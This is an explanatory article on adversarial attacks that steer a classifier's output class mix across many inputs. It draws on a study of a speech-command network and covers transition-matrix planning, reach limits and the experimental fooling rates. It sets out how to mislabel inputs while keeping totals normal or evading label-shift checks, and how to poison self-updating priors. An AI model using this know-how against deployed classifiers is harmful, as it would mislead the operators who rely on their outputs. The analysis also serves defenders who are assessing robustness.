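# Steering a classifier's outputs across many inputs: how the choice of targeted attack trades cost, access and reliability

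## What it means to steer a classifier across many inputs

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, a sound recording or text, and outputs one label from a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier output a wrong label, usually by a change too small for a person to notice.

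Most research on adversarial examples takes one input at a time and looks for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. But many classifiers process thousands of inputs a day, and people often look at the overall proportions, such as the share of customer messages labelled angry or the share of parts on a production line labelled faulty. An attacker who can choose which wrong label each input gets can, with some planning, also choose these proportions. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) formalised this idea in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* and tested it on a neural network that recognises spoken commands.

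### Targeted attacks and the distortion limit

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is a small change to an input, intended to make the classifier output one particular wrong class. If the attacker wants a recording of "yes" to be classified as "stop" and it is classified as "go", the targeted attack has failed. Sometimes only one pair of classes matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malware detector, whose owner worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about the reverse. Controlling how many inputs receive each label usually involves more pairs, because every input that leaves one class has to land in another.

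The attacker also has to choose a distortion limit, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change as a single number. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a limit of ε on an image means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Neither norm suits text very well. In *ACPD*, the code for their study, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano use a normalised edit distance for text, which is roughly the number of characters that have to change relative to the length.

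The usual reason for limiting the size of a change is that a small change should leave the input's meaning alone, and *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes this as the accepted view for images. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-limited attacker a highly limited model of real threats, since a malware author, for instance, needs only a program that still does its harm, however different the file looks. They keep the model anyway because a classifier that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. A bad result on such a test is therefore more informative than a good one.

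In the speech experiments, ε strongly affected the fooling rate, which is the fraction of all inputs whose label the attack changes to a wrong one. Using a targeted version of DeepFool, a standard gradient-based attack, Vadillo and colleagues found that the highest possible fooling rate was 3.93% at ε = 0.0005, 62.80% at ε = 0.01 and 94.86% at ε = 0.15. Even at ε = 0.15, the change was quiet compared with the speech. The average distortion was −54.61 decibels relative to the recording, which puts the loudest point of the change at roughly 1/540 of the loudest point of the speech. Researchers in related work accept −32 decibels, or about 1/40, which would presumably give an attacker room for larger changes.

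A class is reachable for a given input if the attack can make the classifier output it within the limits on distortion and on compute or queries. One recording of "yes" may have eight reachable classes and another may have none, and this unevenness makes the totals hard to control.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attack costs

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower each class score. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can see the target class's score rise as the input changes, but if they contain only the top label, the attacker sees no change until that label changes. An attacker with neither kind of access can use a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute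 model and then applied to the real one, where it may not work.

Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows everything about it except a few replaceable secrets, such as fresh random numbers. A defence that holds against that attacker also holds against one who can only send queries, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. This is sound advice for someone proposing a defence. Someone judging a particular classifier's exposure also needs to consider attackers with less knowledge or access, because what an attack requires determines who could realistically carry it out and what it would cost them.

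The attacker prepares once, then has to do more work for each input. The procedure of Vadillo and colleagues requires a lot of work per input. It computes a targeted attack towards every other class, discards the attacks that fail or exceed ε, and picks one of the remaining targets at random according to a plan. Their speech model has twelve classes, so each recording requires eleven attacks. With DeepFool, which they capped at 30 iterations per attack, that is up to 330 iterations per recording. Eleven attacks is the maximum, though, and an attacker can get the same proportions with less work by drawing the target first, computing only that attack, and drawing again if it fails.

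They first ran trial attacks to learn which moves between classes were possible. In the main experiments, these trials used 500 recordings per class, or 6,000 in all, and took 66,000 targeted attacks before the steering itself began.

Other designs do nearly all the computation in advance. *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling* (2019) describes a neural network that, after training, produces an adversarial example for a new input in a single pass. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) reduces the work per input further, to an addition. It uses universal perturbations, which are fixed changes, each prepared for one label, that the attacker can combine and add to many different images. This could decide whether an attack on a classifier that handles a live stream is feasible, since hundreds of iterations may take longer than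 the time available for each input.

### The class mix and three reasons to change it

The class mix is the proportions in which a classifier outputs its classes over many inputs. The target mix is the class mix that the attacker wants. Let f be the classifier, let y₁ to yₖ be its k classes, and let Φ be the attack, which turns an input x into an altered input Φ(x). Vadillo and colleagues state the attacker's aim as follows, for x drawn from the natural distribution of inputs:

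Pr[ f(Φ(x)) = yᵢ ] = p̃ᵢ, for every class i from 1 to k

Here p̃ᵢ is the share of class i in the target mix. When the attack is applied to inputs as they naturally arrive, the classifier should output class i with probability p̃ᵢ. A second goal is to make as many of the individual labels as possible wrong.

The formula describes probabilities, so the actual mix of labels will vary over a short run. If each label is drawn independently, a class with a target share of 30% will typically come within about 5 percentage points of that share over 100 inputs, and within about half a point over 10,000. The formula also assumes that the attacker controls every input. An attacker who controls only a tenth of the inputs can relabel at most a tenth of them, however good the attack is.

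The most obvious use is to inflate or deflate a reported count. Suppose a company runs 10,000 public posts a day through an emotion classifier, which labels 3,000 of them as angry. Somebody who wants the company to see 1,500 has to move 1,500 posts from "anger" to other labels, which is a fooling rate of only 15% across all posts. In general, the minimum number of labels an attacker must change to reach a target mix is the total increase across the classes that grow. The attacker may therefore need to change only a small share of the labels, but must have access to enough of the right inputs (here, half of the angry posts).

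A second use is to make most labels wrong while the class mix looks normal. For example, the operator of a voice-controlled device might watch only the daily proportions of commands. If the attacker divides all the commands into equally common pairs, such as "yes" and "no" or "left" and "right", and swaps the commands in each pair, every command comes out wrong but the proportions stay the same. Vadillo and colleagues tested this aim on the speech model. All four of their planning methods kept the mix very close to the original, with fooling rates near the highest possible for each ε. As they point out, a normal mix doesn't disguise any single altered input. How well each input is disguised depends on the underlying attack.

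They also assumed that all twelve classes were equally common, which favours the attacker. Suppose that 95 of every 100 parts on a production line are sound and 5 are faulty. An attacker who relabels all 5 faulty parts as sound can relabel only 5 sound parts as faulty without changing the mix, so the fooling rate cannot exceed 10%. More generally, when one class holds a share m of more than half, the fooling rate cannot exceed 2(1 − m). Every faulty part in the example is still passed as sound, so the fooling rate is a poor measure of harm when the rare class is the one that matters. The 2020 paper leaves highly imbalanced problems to future work.

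In the journal version, which has the same title, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2023) added an experiment on classifying emotions in tweets. They report that the attack could change the mix of classes and still evade methods for detecting label shift, a change in how common the classes are while the inputs within each class stay the same.

The remaining aim concerns systems that learn from their own outputs. A prior is the probability a system assigns to a class before it processes the input, and some systems revise their priors after every label they output. Suppose one such system classifies chest scans and sets its prior for pneumonia from its own recent labels. If the evidence in a new scan favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, a prior of 50% gives a 75% probability of pneumonia, and the system labels the scan as pneumonia. If an attacker has steered the earlier labels so that the prior has fallen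 to 20%, the odds become 3 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.8, the probability drops to about 43%, and the system labels the scan as healthy, even though the attacker never altered it. Vadillo and colleagues suggest this as a possible use of their method. Their 2020 experiments measure the class mix and the fooling rate but not the later damage to such a system, so the arithmetic supports the idea but these experiments don't test it.

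In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants crafted samples in the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. The aim may be to raise its overall error, as in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, or to harm chosen classes, as in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022). Steering, by contrast, alters only the inputs that arrive after training. Steering a system's priors comes close to poisoning, however, because that system is still learning from the inputs it receives.

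### Why ordinary attacks do not give this control

An attacker who has a good attack algorithm but no plan for the class mix will also change it, but not to a mix they chose. Vadillo and colleagues used 1,000 recordings per class to compare the speech model's mix on clean recordings with its mix under four well-known attacks: DeepFool, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, Projected Gradient Descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The mix changed considerably, and different algorithms could produce similar mixes. Both findings help the defender, who can treat a changed mix as a warning, and as a better one if the pattern of change is familiar. The comparison covers only one model, and how lopsided the mix becomes will surely vary between models.

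The skew probably arises because some wrong classes are easier to reach than others. Untargeted DeepFool pushes each input across whichever class boundary seems closest, so classes with many close neighbours receive many of the inputs. Switching to targeted attacks does not fix this by itself. If the attacker sends every input to one class, the outputs concentrate there. With randomly chosen targets, the mix of outputs depends on the attack's reach, which is the fraction of inputs from each source class that it can move to each target class.

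Suppose classes A, B and C each make up a third of the inputs. The attacker can push any input into A or B, but can push only 20% of the inputs from A, and 20% of those from B, into C. For each input, the attacker picks at random among the wrong classes it can be pushed into. Every label is then wrong, and the mix of labels shifts from an even three-way split to about 47% A, 47% B and 7% C, so anyone who checks the totals will notice the drop in C.

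Suppose the attacker wants to restore the even split, which requires 33.3% of all inputs to be classified as C. Even if every input from A and B that can reach C is sent there, those inputs make up only 13.3% of the total. The other 20% must be inputs from C that keep their correct label, so the fooling rate can be no higher than 80%. To reach 80%, the attacker has to decide what share of each source class's inputs to aim at each other class and what share to leave alone. Vadillo and colleagues represent these shares as probabilities in a table called the transition matrix, which they compute before the attack begins.

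## Planning which inputs go to which class

The transition matrix has one row for each source class and one column for each class the attacker can aim at, including the source class itself. Take a three-class classifier that labels 50% of its clean inputs A, 30% B and 20% C. The attacker wants 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. Suppose for now that the attacker can move any input to any class. The following matrix then produces the target mix and makes every label wrong.

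| Source class | Share of clean inputs | Aimed at A | Aimed at B | Aimed at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Class A makes up half of all inputs, so its row moves 20% of the total to B and 30% to C. Inputs from B add 10% of the total to A and 20% to C, and inputs from C add 10% each to A and B. The resulting outputs are 20% A, 30% B and 50% C.

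Vadillo and colleagues write this requirement as P · T = P̃, where P is the clean class mix, T is the transition matrix and P̃ is the target mix. For a single class j it means

p₁t₁ⱼ + p₂t₂ⱼ + … + pₖtₖⱼ = p̃ⱼ

where pᵢ is the clean share of class i and tᵢⱼ is the probability with which the attacker aims an input of class i at class j. Each row must also add up to 1. The diagonal entries t₁₁ to tₖₖ are the probabilities of leaving an input alone, so a small diagonal means many wrong labels. Finding the matrix with the smallest diagonal that meets these constraints is a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all sums of variables multiplied by constants. Ordinary software solves small ones almost instantly, and next to the cost of the attacks the planning is usually cheap.

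There is often more than one solution. In the example, the attacker could send between 10% and 30% of the total from A to B, adjust the other moves to compensate, and still make every label wrong. These solutions are equally good only if every move is possible.

The preprint minimises the plain sum of the diagonal entries, but the expected fooling rate is 1 − (p₁t₁₁ + … + pₖtₖₖ), which weights each entry by how common its class is. Minimising the plain sum also maximises the expected fooling rate in the speech experiments, where all classes were equally common, but not in the three-class example. There, leaving 10% of all inputs unaltered adds 0.2 to the plain sum if those inputs come from A and 0.5 if they come from C, so the plain sum can favour a plan that leaves more inputs unaltered overall. An estimate of the worst possible fooling rate should therefore use the weighted sum.

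### From the matrix to a single input

The matrix describes whole classes, but reach varies from one input to the next. Vadillo and colleagues therefore adjust the row to each input once they have tried every target on it. The input's own class always counts as reachable, because the attacker can simply leave the input alone. They set the entries for unreachable classes to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again:

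t′ᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ ÷ (the sum of tᵢᵣ over all reachable classes r)

Finally, the attacker draws a class at random with these probabilities and submits the version of the input made for that class.

Suppose an input from class A has the row (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the attack can push it into C but not into B. Removing the entry for B leaves only 0.6, which rescales to 1, so the input always goes to C. If the attack can reach neither B nor C, the remaining entries add up to zero, the formula is undefined, and the attacker has to leave the input alone.

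Rescaling keeps the attack going when a move fails, but it changes the totals. Suppose 20% of the inputs from A can't reach B and every other move still works. Those inputs all go to C, and the final mix is 20% A, 26% B and 54% C instead of the target 20%, 30% and 50%. So a matrix can satisfy P · T = P̃ and still miss the target when the attacker uses it.

The procedure also assumes that the classifier labels clean inputs correctly. If it doesn't, the attacker can plan from the classifier's labels for them and still get the planned class mix. But some of the moves will then change a wrong label to the right one, which lowers the fooling rate.

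### Which target mixes are possible when every class is reachable

Even with full reach, the attacker can't always make every label wrong. If every label is wrong, all the inputs labelled A must come from other classes, and those classes supply only 1 − p_A of the total. The target share of A therefore can't be larger than 1 − p_A. The same holds for every other class, which gives the condition

pᵢ + p̃ᵢ ≤ 1, for every class i

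In the example, the sums are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for C, so the target meets the condition. With full reach, the condition is also sufficient. Each input can move to any class except its own, so inputs from any two source classes can between them fill every class. A bottleneck can therefore involve only one source class, and the condition rules that out.

At most one class can break the condition, because the sums for all the classes add up to 2. If class i breaks it, at least a share pᵢ + p̃ᵢ − 1 of all inputs must keep their correct label. For example, raising class A's share from 50% to 80% would leave at least 30% of all inputs correctly labelled, so the fooling rate could not exceed 70%. When the mix is unchanged and one class has a share m of more than half, both shares equal m, and the same rule gives the limit of 2(1 − m).

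An attacker who cares only about the class totals has to alter only as many inputs as the growing classes gain, which here is 30% of all inputs. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes, (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) ÷ 2. The plan that alters the fewest inputs moves 60% of A's inputs directly to C and leaves the rest unchanged. Over 10,000 inputs, it alters 3,000, compared with all 10,000 for the matrix above. In general, the attacker can find such a plan by maximizing the weighted diagonal instead of minimizing it.

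If the attacker controls a random part of the stream, that part must be at least 60% of the whole, because only half of it comes from A and the plan requires access to 60% of the inputs from A. An attacker who can pick out inputs from A before altering anything needs access to only 30% of the inputs. In general, the attacker must control at least a fraction 1 − p̃ᵢ/pᵢ of the inputs from each class that has to shrink.

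### When some moves fail

Now suppose the attack is weaker. It can move 30% of the inputs from A into B, 30% of the inputs from A into C, and 50% of the inputs from B into C. No other move succeeds.

The attacker can now move only 15% of all inputs directly from A to C, half of what the plan that altered the fewest inputs needed. To make up the difference, the attacker can move another 15% of all inputs from A to B and 15% from B to C. The inputs moved from B to C are ones that started in B, so no input moves twice and B's share stays the same. The result is again 20% A, 30% B and 50% C, but the attacker has altered 45% of all inputs instead of 30%.

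This plan moves 60% of the inputs in class A. The attacker can do that if the 30% that can become B and the 30% that can become C don't overlap, but the reach figures don't show whether they do. If they are the same inputs, the other 70% of class A can't move, so A's share can't fall below 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, which misses the 20% target.

The average reach is identical in both cases, so the owner of the classifier can't tell from a table of averages whether the target mix is possible. Heavy overlap seems more likely than none, because an ambiguous input near several class boundaries is probably easy to push into any of those classes, while a clear-cut input is probably hard to push into any other class. The amount of overlap will differ between models, and the owner can measure it by recording which classes are reachable for each input. The experimental code from Vadillo and colleagues already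 stores, for every input and target class, whether the attack succeeded, how many steps it took and how large the change was.

Average reach does set a ceiling on how far a class can grow. Even if every input that can reach class j goes there, its share can't exceed

pⱼ + the sum of pᵢrᵢⱼ over all other classes i

where rᵢⱼ is the reach from class i to class j. For C, the ceiling is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, exactly the target share. Overlap doesn't affect this ceiling, because it concerns only one destination at a time. It does affect how far a class can shrink. The floor on the share of class i is pᵢ multiplied by the fraction of its inputs for which no other class is reachable. For A, that is 20% if the reachable inputs are all different and 35% if they are the same.

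Both limits are cases of a more general test. For any group of classes, the combined target share must be at least as large as the share of inputs that start in the group and can't be moved out of it. If every group passes, the target mix is achievable. This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about how much can pass through a network. With 12 classes, there are 4,094 groups to check, excluding the empty group and the group of all classes. A computer can check them easily once the classes each input can reach have been recorded.

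### Four ways to compute the matrix

The journal paper by Vadillo and colleagues describes four strategies for computing the transition matrix T, called AM, UBM, EWTM and CRM in the accompanying code. EWTM stands for Element-wise Transformation Method, and AM matches the label "agnostic method" in one of the preprint's figures. UBM and CRM presumably refer to the upper bounds and the chain rule of probability that those two strategies use. All four impose P · T = P̃ and reduce T's diagonal, but they differ in how much they account for which moves will succeed.

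| Method | What it uses | How reach enters the plan | Variables for 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Clean class mix only | It doesn't | up to 288 |
| UBM | Average reach for each pair of classes | As an upper limit on each entry, with slack | up to 432 |
| EWTM | Average reach for each pair of classes | As a starting matrix that the method reweights | 145 |
| CRM | The full set of reachable classes for each input | As a separate plan for each set | up to 589,824 |

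AM needs the clean class mix but no trial attacks. Because it ignores reach, its solution could easily put all the probability in a row on one or two moves, leaving the attacker no alternative if those moves fail for some input. Vadillo and colleagues therefore reward solutions that give every move between different classes at least a small probability. They capped the rewarded minimum at 0.01 in their experiments. Even this small probability means the attacker will usually have a move that works for any input with a reachable wrong class.

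An attacker with full reach does not need to know the clean class mix. If every row of the matrix is the target mix, the outputs match the target whatever the clean mix is, even if it changes from week to week. However, some draws then land on the input's own class, which lowers the fooling rate. In the example, it would be 71% instead of 100%.

UBM also takes into account how often the attack could move trial inputs from one class to another. If only 30% of trial inputs from A could be moved to C, the corresponding entry should ideally be at most 0.3. Strict limits often leave no valid matrix, particularly when ε is small, so Vadillo and colleagues let each entry exceed its limit by some slack and add that slack to the quantity they minimise.

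The preprint's formula penalises slack and unaltered inputs equally. An entry that exceeds its limit by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total penalty, as does leaving an extra 0.1 of a class unaltered. In the weak-reach example, a matrix that respects every limit has a diagonal sum of 1.9 and no slack. The zero-diagonal matrix from the start of the section, which relies heavily on impossible moves, needs slack of 1.9 and so gets the same total. The small reward for non-zero entries then makes the formula favour the unrealistic matrix. A higher penalty on slack would keep the plan closer to what the attack can do, but would make the diagonal larger.

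EWTM uses the same averages differently. For each source class, it counts the class itself as fully reachable and divides the reach figures by their total to get a row of probabilities. For A in the weak-reach example, the figures 1, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875. EWTM then multiplies each entry by a separate factor, chosen to meet the constraints while keeping the diagonal and the largest factor small. A rare move can thus receive a high probability, which in effect means that the attacker makes it whenever possible. A move that never succeeded in the trials starts at zero and stays there, and with too many zeros EWTM finds no valid matrix.

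Vadillo and colleagues say the starting matrix results from choosing evenly among each input's reachable classes. This is exactly true only if all inputs from a class have the same number of reachable classes. In the example, the starting row leaves 62.5% of class A in place. Choosing evenly would leave 70% in place if different inputs reach B and C (the 40% that can't move and half of the rest), or 80% if the same inputs reach both. The starting matrix is still a sensible summary of which moves are easier, but it doesn't show how much the sets of inputs that can reach each class overlap.

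CRM keeps that information. For each source class, it estimates how often each possible set of reachable classes occurs, and then chooses separate target probabilities for each set. In the weak-reach example with different inputs, class A has three sets: 40% of its inputs can only stay in A, 30% can stay or become B, and 30% can stay or become C. The method can send everything in the second group to B and everything in the third to C. Adding up over the sets gives the entry of the transition matrix:

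tᵢⱼ = the sum, over all sets S, of P(S | i) × P(j | i, S)

Here P(S | i) is the probability that an input from class i has the reachable set S, and P(j | i, S) is the probability that the attacker then aims it at class j.

The difficulty is the number of variables. With k classes there are 2ᵏ possible sets, so a separate probability for each set, source and target gives up to 2ᵏ·k² variables. For 12 classes that is 589,824, or 159,744 after leaving out sets that lack the source class and targets outside the set. The full version is infeasible for 1,000 classes, but an attacker could restrict it to the sets that occurred in the trials. 500 trial inputs from a class can produce at most 500 different sets.

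CRM often had no solution, so Vadillo and colleagues made two changes to it. They used Laplace smoothing, which gives some probability to sets that never occurred in the trials, and they set the frequency of inputs that can't move at all to zero. Both changes make it easier to find a matrix but make the estimates less realistic. If the smoothing adds one imaginary observation for each of the 2,048 sets that contain the source class, the 500 real recordings per class supply only about a fifth of the total weight. That might help explain why CRM matched the target mixes less closely than EWTM in the speech tests, even though it starts with the most information.

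The version without these changes is more useful for someone assessing their own classifier, because failure to find a solution shows that the target mix isn't exactly achievable given the reach measured in the trials. At the largest distortion limit, ε = 0.15, that version found a valid plan in only 46.2% of trials with random target mixes, even though the attack could fool nearly 95% of the recordings. A few hard-to-move inputs are enough to rule out an exact match. For example, with 12 equally common classes, reducing one class to 1% of the outputs requires moving 88% of its inputs. This is a strict test, since an attacker who would accept 2% instead of 1% has an easier task.

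### How the draw can undo the plan

A realistic matrix can perform worse than an unrealistic one because of the rescaling step. In the weak-reach example, only one matrix meets the constraints and stays within the measured reach. Its rows are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for A, (0, 0.5, 0.5) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. UBM without slack and EWTM both give this matrix.

The entry for leaving A alone is 0.4 because 40% of the inputs from A can't move. But the procedure also applies this entry to the inputs that can move. An input that can become B but not C has entries of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which rescale to a 57% chance of staying in A and a 43% chance of moving to B. The plan needed all of these inputs to move. The procedure therefore allows for the immovable inputs twice, in class B as well as in A.

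The table compares the resulting percentages of classes A, B and C with those from the zero-diagonal matrix and from separate probabilities for each reachable set.

| How the attacker chooses targets | If different A inputs reach B and C | If the same A inputs reach both |
|---|---|---|
| Target mix | 20 / 30 / 50 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Zero-diagonal matrix | 20 / 30 / 50 | 35 / 21 / 44 |
| Reach-limited matrix | 37 / 29 / 34 | 41 / 27 / 32 |
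| Separate probabilities for each reachable set | 20 / 30 / 50 | no exact plan exists |

The zero-diagonal matrix does well here because it moves every input that can move, which this target happens to require. If the attacker had wanted a milder change, to 35% A, 30% B and 35% C, a zero-diagonal matrix would still have produced 20% A, 30% B and 50% C in the case with different inputs. It gives a high fooling rate but little control over the mix of classes when reach is weak.

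CRM computes separate probabilities for each reachable set, and using them would avoid the double counting. But in the preprint's algorithm, the attacker draws from the transition matrix, which averages over the sets, and the code's README describes the same draw. In the example, this averaging gives the row (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) again, with the same error. An attacker who used the probabilities for the input's own reachable set would do better. An attacker with the same targeted attack could therefore probably be more accurate than the published methods, so an owner shouldn't treat the published methods' errors as a safety margin.

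### Trying every target or drawing first

Instead of trying all k − 1 wrong classes, an attacker can first draw a target from the same row of the matrix and attack only that class. If the attack fails, the attacker removes that class from the row, rescales the remaining entries and draws again. Drawing the input's own class ends the process without a further attack.

A simple argument, which doesn't come from Vadillo and colleagues, shows why the proportions stay the same. Suppose a row gives 0.2 to class X, 0.3 to Y and 0.5 to Z, and only X and Y are reachable. Trying all three targets and rescaling gives X 40% and Y 60%. If the attacker draws first, X comes up 20% of the time and Y 30%. The other half of the time, the attacker draws Z, fails, and draws again with 40% for X and 60% for Y. The total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 for X and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 for Y. The same holds with more classes,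 because removing a failed class never changes the proportions among the rest.

How much work this saves depends on how often an input can reach a given wrong class. Suppose there are 12 classes, the diagonal is zero, and each wrong class is reachable with probability r, independently of the others. The expected number of attacks per input is then (1 − (1 − r)¹¹) ÷ r. This is 1.1 when r is 0.9, 3.3 when r is 0.3 and 6.9 when r is 0.1, compared with 11 for trying every target. The saving will be smaller if failures cluster on the same inputs, since the attacker has to try all 11 targets to establish that an input can't be moved to another class. Failed attacks also tend to take more computation than successful ones. DeepFool stops as soon as it reaches the target class, but a failed attempt runs to the iteration limit.

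The two procedures match only if the result of each attack doesn't depend on when the attacker tries it. That holds when every attempt has its own fixed limit on steps or queries. If all the attempts on one input share a single budget, an early failure leaves less for the next target. Targets that need many steps will then fail more often than the matrix indicates, and the mix will shift towards the easy classes.

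Trying every target makes sense before the attack begins, because UBM, EWTM and CRM all require results for the moves that fail as well as those that succeed. All three can use the same trial attacks, so CRM's extra information requires more planning but no more attacks. Trying every target is also useful in experiments, because the code computes each attack once and reuses the stored results for many target mixes and for any tighter limit on distortion or the number of steps.

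An owner can do the same with a sample of their own inputs to see how reach changes as the limits tighten. The stored results give only a lower bound on reach, because if the stored attack on an input is too large for a tighter ε, a different attack towards the same class might still fit.

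## When the attacker has the model's weights

How many classes an attacker can move an input into depends partly on how well they search. White-box access makes the search much easier, because a gradient shows how to change every number in the input at once. A one-second recording in the speech experiments consists of 16,000 numbers. If changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction moves the target class's score 0.0001 closer to the top score, changing all of them moves it about 1.6 closer, which may be enough to change the label.

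Vadillo and colleagues tested their planning methods with four attacks that use gradients in different ways.

### Four targeted attacks

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step. Its targeted form is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, yₜ))

Here L(x, yₜ) is the cross-entropy loss for the target class yₜ, which falls as the classifier gives that class a higher probability, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so almost every number in the input changes by exactly ε. The attack needs one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The gradient describes the classifier only close to the original input, so it may be inaccurate once the input has moved by ε, and the attack has no later step to correct the error.

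Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps and computes a new gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ − α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, yₜ)) )

The step size is α, and Proj returns any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. Vadillo and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps. Both attacks work by raising the target's probability. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual approach for classifiers that give each input one label.

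DeepFool estimates how far away the class boundary is and moves there. Let g be the target's score minus the original class's score, and let w be the gradient of that difference. Each step is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (|g| ÷ ‖w‖²) · w

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of w. If the target is 3 points behind and ‖w‖ is 2, the step has length 1.5. For a classifier whose scores were linear, this would land exactly on the boundary between the two classes. Real networks aren't linear, so the attack repeats the step until the classifier outputs the target or it reaches its limit, again 30 steps. DeepFool has no built-in distortion limit.

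The rule compares the target only with the original class, so the classifier may output a third class instead. Say the scores are 5 for "yes", 4 for "go" and 2 for "stop", and the attacker wants "stop". A step might bring both "yes" and "stop" to 3.5 while "go" stays at 4, so the classifier outputs "go". The difference g between "yes" and "stop" is now close to zero, which makes the next steps tiny. This may be one reason why, as Vadillo and colleagues note, more iterations would increase DeepFool's reach.

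The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem by comparing the target with every other class. In the version they used, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( highest other score − target score, 0 )

The first term keeps the change small, and the second stays positive until the target has the top score. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore runs a binary search for each input, between a value of c that fails and one that works. To keep every number within the valid range, usually 0 to 1, the attack writes x′ as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimises u, which can take any value. The limit was 1,000 steps.

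| Attack | How ε applies | Steps per target | Steps for all 11 targets | Steps for the 66,000 planning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Sets the size of the change (ℓ∞) | 1 | 11 | 66,000 |
| PGD | Caps the change during the attack (ℓ∞) | up to 30 | up to 330 | up to 1.98 million |
| DeepFool | Filters the results afterwards (ℓ2) | up to 30 | up to 330 | up to 1.98 million |
| Carlini–Wagner | Filters the results afterwards (ℓ2) | up to 1,000 | up to 11,000 | up to 66 million |

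The last row would be several times higher if every value of c gets its own 1,000 steps.

### The speech-command experiment

Vadillo and colleagues attacked a convolutional network of a kind designed for small devices. It sorted recordings into ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus silence and unknown words. They drew 1,000 recordings per class, planned the attack on half of them, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. They repeated this with 50 random splits for each of 100 target mixes. The recordings came from the dataset's training set, so if the classifier had been trained on the same ones, the attack's reach on new recordings could be somewhat different.

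The target mixes came from a distribution that makes every possible mix equally likely. On average, the most common class in such a mix gets about 26% of the outputs and the rarest about 0.7%, whereas each class started with 8.3%. This is a demanding test because an attacker has to change at least 35% of the labels, on average, to produce a target mix.

The table gives the fooling rates with DeepFool, in percent. AM does not measure reach, UBM and EWTM use average reach, and CRM uses the set of classes each input can reach.

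| ε | Highest possible | AM | UBM | EWTM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.93 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 3.90 |
| 0.001 | 11.47 | 11.17 | 9.44 | 6.87 | 11.29 |
| 0.0025 | 32.02 | 31.58 | 29.94 | 23.59 | 31.55 |
| 0.005 | 47.44 | 46.98 | 45.59 | 38.65 | 46.88 |
| 0.01 | 62.80 | 62.36 | 61.34 | 53.60 | 62.23 |
| 0.05 | 87.54 | 87.29 | 87.19 | 79.66 | 87.26 |
| 0.1 | 92.48 | 92.31 | 92.33 | 85.21 | 92.31 |
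| 0.15 | 94.86 | 94.69 | 94.71 | 87.84 | 94.70 |

AM and CRM fooled the classifier on nearly every input where the attack could succeed. EWTM matched the target mixes most closely, but its fooling rate was about 8 percentage points lower (7 to 9 for ε ≥ 0.0025). It therefore suits an attacker who cares more about achieving a particular mix than about maximizing wrong labels.

For ε of 0.05 and above, the average error in a class's share was at most about 3 percentage points for UBM, EWTM and CRM, and the largest error for any class was below 9 points. Vadillo and colleagues call this a very high similarity, which seems generous. With twelve classes, an average error of 3 points means that 18% of all outputs would have to change class to match the target. Without an attack, 35% would have to change, so an attack with that error removes only about half of the mismatch. Random variation in a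 test of 6,000 recordings would account for only about 0.3 points of error per class.

The reported errors are upper bounds across three methods and three distortion limits, so the best combination is probably more accurate. The order of the classes by frequency was also mostly right, with a rank correlation above 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). An attacker who wants "stop" to look like the most common command would therefore often succeed, but one who needs it to make up exactly 26% of the outputs could miss by several points.

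At small distortion limits, the attack can't change enough labels. At ε = 0.0025 it can change at most 32% of them, fewer than the average target mix requires. But when the attacker wanted to keep the original mix, the match was closest at the smallest limits, because the attack left most inputs alone.

### When no valid plan exists

AM, UBM and CRM found a plan that met their constraints in every trial. EWTM found one in 38.8% of trials at ε = 0.0005, 99.9% at 0.001 and 100% at 0.0025 and above. Finding a plan in every trial is weak evidence that AM is effective, since the attack could change fewer than 4% of the labels at ε = 0.0005.

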